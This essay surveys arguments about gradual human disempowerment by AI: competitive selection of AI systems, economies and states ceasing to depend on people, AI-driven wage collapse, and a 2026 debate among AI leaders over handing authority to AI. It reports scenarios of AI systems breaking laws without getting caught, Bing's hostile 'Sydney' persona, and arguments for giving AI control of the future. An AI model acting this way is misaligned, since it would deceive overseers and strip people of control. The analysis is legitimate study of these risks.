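The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that evolution by natural selection requires: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer and Microsoft's current browser runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones and imitate whatever sells.

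Hendrycks expects people to give up decisions gradually. In his scenario, a company checks its AI's work carefully at first. After a year without a serious mistake, it drops the checks to save money, and later it gives the AI vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that do this.

How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose AI-run companies start with 1% of a market and grow 30% a year, while the others grow 5%. The AI-run companies will have half the market in about 22 years. If they grow only 10% a year, it will take about 99 years, which leaves plenty of time to change the rules.

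Hendrycks also expects competition to favor selfish AI systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to earn its company more, and other companies will copy it. His definition is broad enough that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish.

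This second claim is weaker than the first, because selection favors whatever the environment rewards, and people can change the rewards. If breaking a law earns $1 million and carries a 5% chance of a $10 million fine, the average gain is $500,000 and lawbreaking systems will spread. Raising the fine to $30 million turns that into an average loss of $500,000. Hendrycks himself proposes regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation. These measures work only if they apply to every competitor. No court can fine rival armies, so his argument is strongest for them.

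### How the economy, culture and the state depend on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions cannot run without them. This dependence is easy to miss because it has always existed. The argument does not require AI systems to be selfish.

About 60% of American national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Companies grow coffee and ship it to cafés because people with wages will pay for it. If AI does the work, less of the money will go to workers, and companies will cater to whoever receives it instead. Expectations alone can start this shift, since students will not spend years learning a job they expect a machine to take.

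Culture has depended on people to carry its ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out something similar in models from other companies.

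States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, makes the same point about police and civil servants in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). He fears that a state with autonomous weapons and revenue from data centers would no longer have to bargain with its people.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil money and therefore depend less on their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they come first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries, so it is only a partial test.

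The three losses can make one another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that checks and balances between institutions would be enough, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome.

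Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely humans are to be displaced without a conflict. Governments have overruled strong commercial incentives before, as when they banned child labor and limited working hours. But workers could strike for those reforms, and employers could not replace them all. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have the most power to protect their position now, while they are still needed, and will have less each year.

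### Comparative advantage and the ten-cent wage

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that an AI and a human worker can each do two kinds of work, with these invented amounts per hour:

| | Diagnoses | Letters |
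|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 |
| Worker | 1 | 5 |

The AI can make two diagnoses in the time it takes to write one letter, while the worker needs as long for one diagnosis as for five letters. If the AI's owner pays the worker the value of one diagnosis per letter, the worker earns the value of five diagnoses an hour instead of one, and the owner gets each letter for half the value of the diagnoses the AI would have made instead of writing it.

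The economist Noah Smith makes an optimistic case based on comparative advantage in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that because computing power is limited, it should go to the work where AI has the greatest advantage, leaving the rest to people. As AI becomes more valuable, more is lost by using it for work that people could do instead.

But the principle guarantees only that people will have something worth trading, not that they can live on what they earn from it. In the example, an hour of human work saves half an hour of AI time, so the owner will never pay more for that hour of work than half an hour of AI time costs.

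| Price of an hour of AI time | Highest possible wage per hour |
|---|---|
| $100 | $50 |
| $10 | $5 |
| $0.20 | $0.10 |

Smith's argument works in the top row, where AI time is scarce. In the bottom row, its supply is elastic because companies build more chips and power stations whenever the price of an hour of AI time rises above the 20 cents it costs to provide. Ten cents' worth of computing then replaces an hour of a person's work, so the wage tends towards ten cents. The worker still has a comparative advantage in letters, but a twelve-hour day pays $1.20, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

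Cars largely displaced horses without a conflict. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No law of economics ensures that there are as many jobs as people who want them. The comparison with horses applies to people's wages but not necessarily to their incomes, because people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares in the companies whose technology replaces them.

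### What economists' models predict

For two centuries, average wages have risen alongside automation. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AGI may break this pattern if it can replace workers in every task, since earlier machines replaced them only in some. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a standard production model, in which wages fall if AGI is a close substitute for workers, but the gains can spread widely if it complements them.

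The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out the long run in more detail. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy cannot keep growing unless it keeps expanding bottleneck work, but it can do without more of the supplementary kind. If AI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing, AI eventually takes on all the bottlenecks. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

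Y = A × (Q + C × H)

Y is output, Q is computing power, and A is the output per unit of computing power. H is the number of workers, and C is the computing power needed to do what one worker does, which Restrepo lets differ by skill. Each worker earns A × C, the value of the computing power they save.

Suppose A is $1, C is 10 units and there are 100 workers. With 1,000 units of computing power, output is $2,000, and half of it goes to labor. With 99,000 units, output is 50 times as large, at $100,000, and labor gets 1%. Each worker earns $10 in both cases.

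Smith's division of labor does not last in this model. If people did all of one kind of bottleneck work and AI did the rest, growth would stop, because the number of people is fixed. AI therefore has to do some of that bottleneck work too, and once it does, its cost sets people's pay. People may keep doing supplementary work, but only at wages too low to make automating it worthwhile.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn more than in a world without AI. A group of them could always produce things the old way, so in a competitive market they would not accept less on average. If human skill and computing power are the only scarce things, prices must therefore have fallen so far that the ten-cent hourly wage buys at least as much as an hour's wage did before AI.

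Wages can fall below subsistence if something else is scarce, such as land or energy. Suppose a family can grow $8,000 worth of food a year on land it rents for $2,000. It can live by its own work however cheap computers become. If the owner of a data center then offers $10,000 a year to put solar panels on the same land, a family that rents has to leave, while a family that owns the land can earn more by renting it out than it did by farming. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because people own these things. Ownership would protect people unevenly, since some own a lot of land and many own none.

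In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would benefit. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, but moving from today's partial automation to full automation might leave workers worse off. They also expect the change to be slow. By one estimate they cite, people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

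Some of their evidence for slowness is now out of date. In October 2025 they noted that the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was only 16%, and suggested that beating people at such tasks might take vastly more computing power. About a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize. Physical work may be a more lasting obstacle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a separate, higher cost for automating it. Labor then keeps a share of income even if computing power grows without limit, but only as long as robots remain expensive.

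Rising wages would not be much reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path on which wages rise for years as AI automates tasks one by one, then collapse before it has taken the last of them. Wages rise while many tasks still need people, because workers are scarce and AI makes them more productive. They fall near the end because too many people compete for the few remaining tasks. Restrepo finds that wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing power holds automation back, but if the obstacle is a missing algorithm, its discovery can suddenly lower wages for a whole profession.

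Restrepo's paper barely changed the views of two economists who discussed it on the blog Empiricrafting. One had put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70% and raised it to 71% after reading the paper, while the other stayed agnostic.

### Ownership, taxes and services that people want from people

People could keep their incomes even if wages fell. If national output grew from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fell from 60 to 10, a tax of about 5% on all other income would replace the lost wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing the income from it. Workers who lost their jobs would also gain from the change if their pension funds owned chips.

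Demand for human work could have the same effect without a tax. In this example, people would have to spend another 5% of output on work they want other people to do. Thompson and colleagues mention sport, where spectators pay partly to see a human being struggle to win. Restrepo is sceptical about caring professions. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, was available at any hour and never got tired. If customers will accept a machine at some price, that price limits the human wage. Only work that a machine cannot replace at any price, like the athlete's, is exempt from this limit, and it is hard to believe that billions of people could live on such work.

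There would therefore be enough money, but it is less clear whether its owners would keep sharing it. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power. A universal income is more secure if a parliament grants it while workers can still strike than if people ask for it once they no longer can, but a later parliament could still cut it.

### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

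Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people keep their wealth or become richer, but AI systems control a growing share of everything else. In the absolute kind, people struggle to afford food or energy even though the economy is nominally rich.

Losing relative influence is not obviously a disaster in itself. Icelanders live very well even though Iceland has almost no say in world affairs. Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he says he expects even AI systems that do not share human goals to be conscious and to have human-like social and moral concepts. He would give them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share all his values.

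The comparison with children is weak partly because it is an open question whether AI systems will be conscious. Children also take over from their parents slowly and depend on the same air, food and climate, so a world that suits them will also suit other people, whereas AI systems need electricity and cooling and could do without farmland.

Kulveit and colleagues also answer that people who could no longer direct resources would lose the chance to decide what the future is for, even if they were comfortable. They add that relative loss could become absolute loss. If people's incomes double while the rest of the economy grows a hundredfold, they are better off until they have to bid against it for land. Iceland's safety depends on laws, allies, and neighbors who have much the same needs as Icelanders. A human minority in a machine economy would need comparable protections, and would have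 little power to restore them if they failed.

### The handover debate of autumn 2026

By late 2026, leaders of AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should deliberately hand authority to AI. Dean Ball gave the debate one of its names in a lecture at Harvard on October 22, which OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*. Ball starts with a hypothetical company that does better without human managers. If this happened throughout the economy, he argues, competition would drive people to give up control of commerce, and markets might come to serve machines as much as people. He allows that people could benefit greatly if the machines held them in high regard, but complains that many people in the industry take "the termination of human primacy" for granted and seldom say so.

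Ball calls his position "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he holds that people are entitled to stay in charge because they built civilization. His remedies include not building certain kinds of AI, restricting knowledge of the most advanced systems to a trusted few and perhaps nationalizing the industry. He also offers a positive vision in which AI helps people learn more and ask bolder questions. The student magazine agrees with his aim but is not persuaded by this vision because it gives no role to virtue or values. It also objects that his restrictions could leave a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, with a monopoly. Concentrating AI in fewer hands would do little for most people's influence.

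Alexandr Wang of Meta joined the discussion with a post on November 22, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. TheWrap quotes the post in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang wrote that the remaining gaps before AI greatly surpassed people in every field were in specialized know-how, experiments and "plumbing", and no longer in intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people controlling a system 1,000 times smarter than them. He concluded that society should not accept a "handover" and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

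The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that Wang did not say whether Meta was on that path. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a second post from the next day, in which he added that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. This might make the gap between AI and people grow more slowly, but it would not stop customers from using those services to replace their staff.

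Sam Altman of OpenAI said in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." In a 2017 blog post, however, he wrote that people could either merge with machines or serve as a "biological bootloader" for them and then fade away, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. By May 2026 he was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them."

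On November 25, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. People familiar with discussions inside the company told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in 2024 had imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to people. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

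Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He applied the same argument to government by AI. He had mixed views on whether an AI should drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish, which he considered a separate question. He wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors, and he thought it might make sense to slow some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human agency while selling much the same products.

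The report and the rebuttal are mostly compatible, because Mills described what some employees think and Amodei described what he himself thinks. Mowshowitz found the rebuttal consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The nearest thing he found to a contrary statement was an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which Mills also cites. Mowshowitz doubts the slide went through full corporate approval. But he argues that none of the companies has a stable alternative to a handover, apart from not building superintelligence. In the same discussion, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gave a reason for this. He said that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but organizations that give more of themselves to AI have tended to succeed.

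### Delegating a task and keeping the power to take it back

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but whether people can take a task back matters more than its size. A passenger who lets a car drive to the airport has only delegated a task. If a country has let AI run its power grid for 20 years and no longer has engineers who can run it, the country has also given up some control over the grid, even if a minister is still legally in charge.

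To take work back from AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, have the authority to act, and have another way to get the work done at a cost they can bear. Competition can remove that affordable alternative without anyone deciding to. Suppose an AI does work for $2 million a year that would cost a company $50 million with human staff. The company can stop using the AI whenever it likes, but it will go bankrupt if its rivals keep using theirs. A government could make the whole industry switch back at once, provided it could do without the industry's output in the meantime and foreign competitors did not take over the market.

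Ball's scenario could come about even if everyone followed Amodei's principles. Voters could still choose their government, and companies could have good reasons for each task they handed over to AI. But the government could eventually become unable to run or correct the economy without AI, and so lose most of the means to use the authority it still had.

People can deliberately preserve some of their ability to work without AI. If a power company ran its grid without AI for one day in every 30, it would give up about 3% of the savings from using AI and find out whether its staff could still do the job. A competitor that skipped the exercise would keep that 3%, so a regulator would probably have to require every company to do it. A superintelligence would also do a great deal of work that people could never do, and no such exercise is possible for that work.
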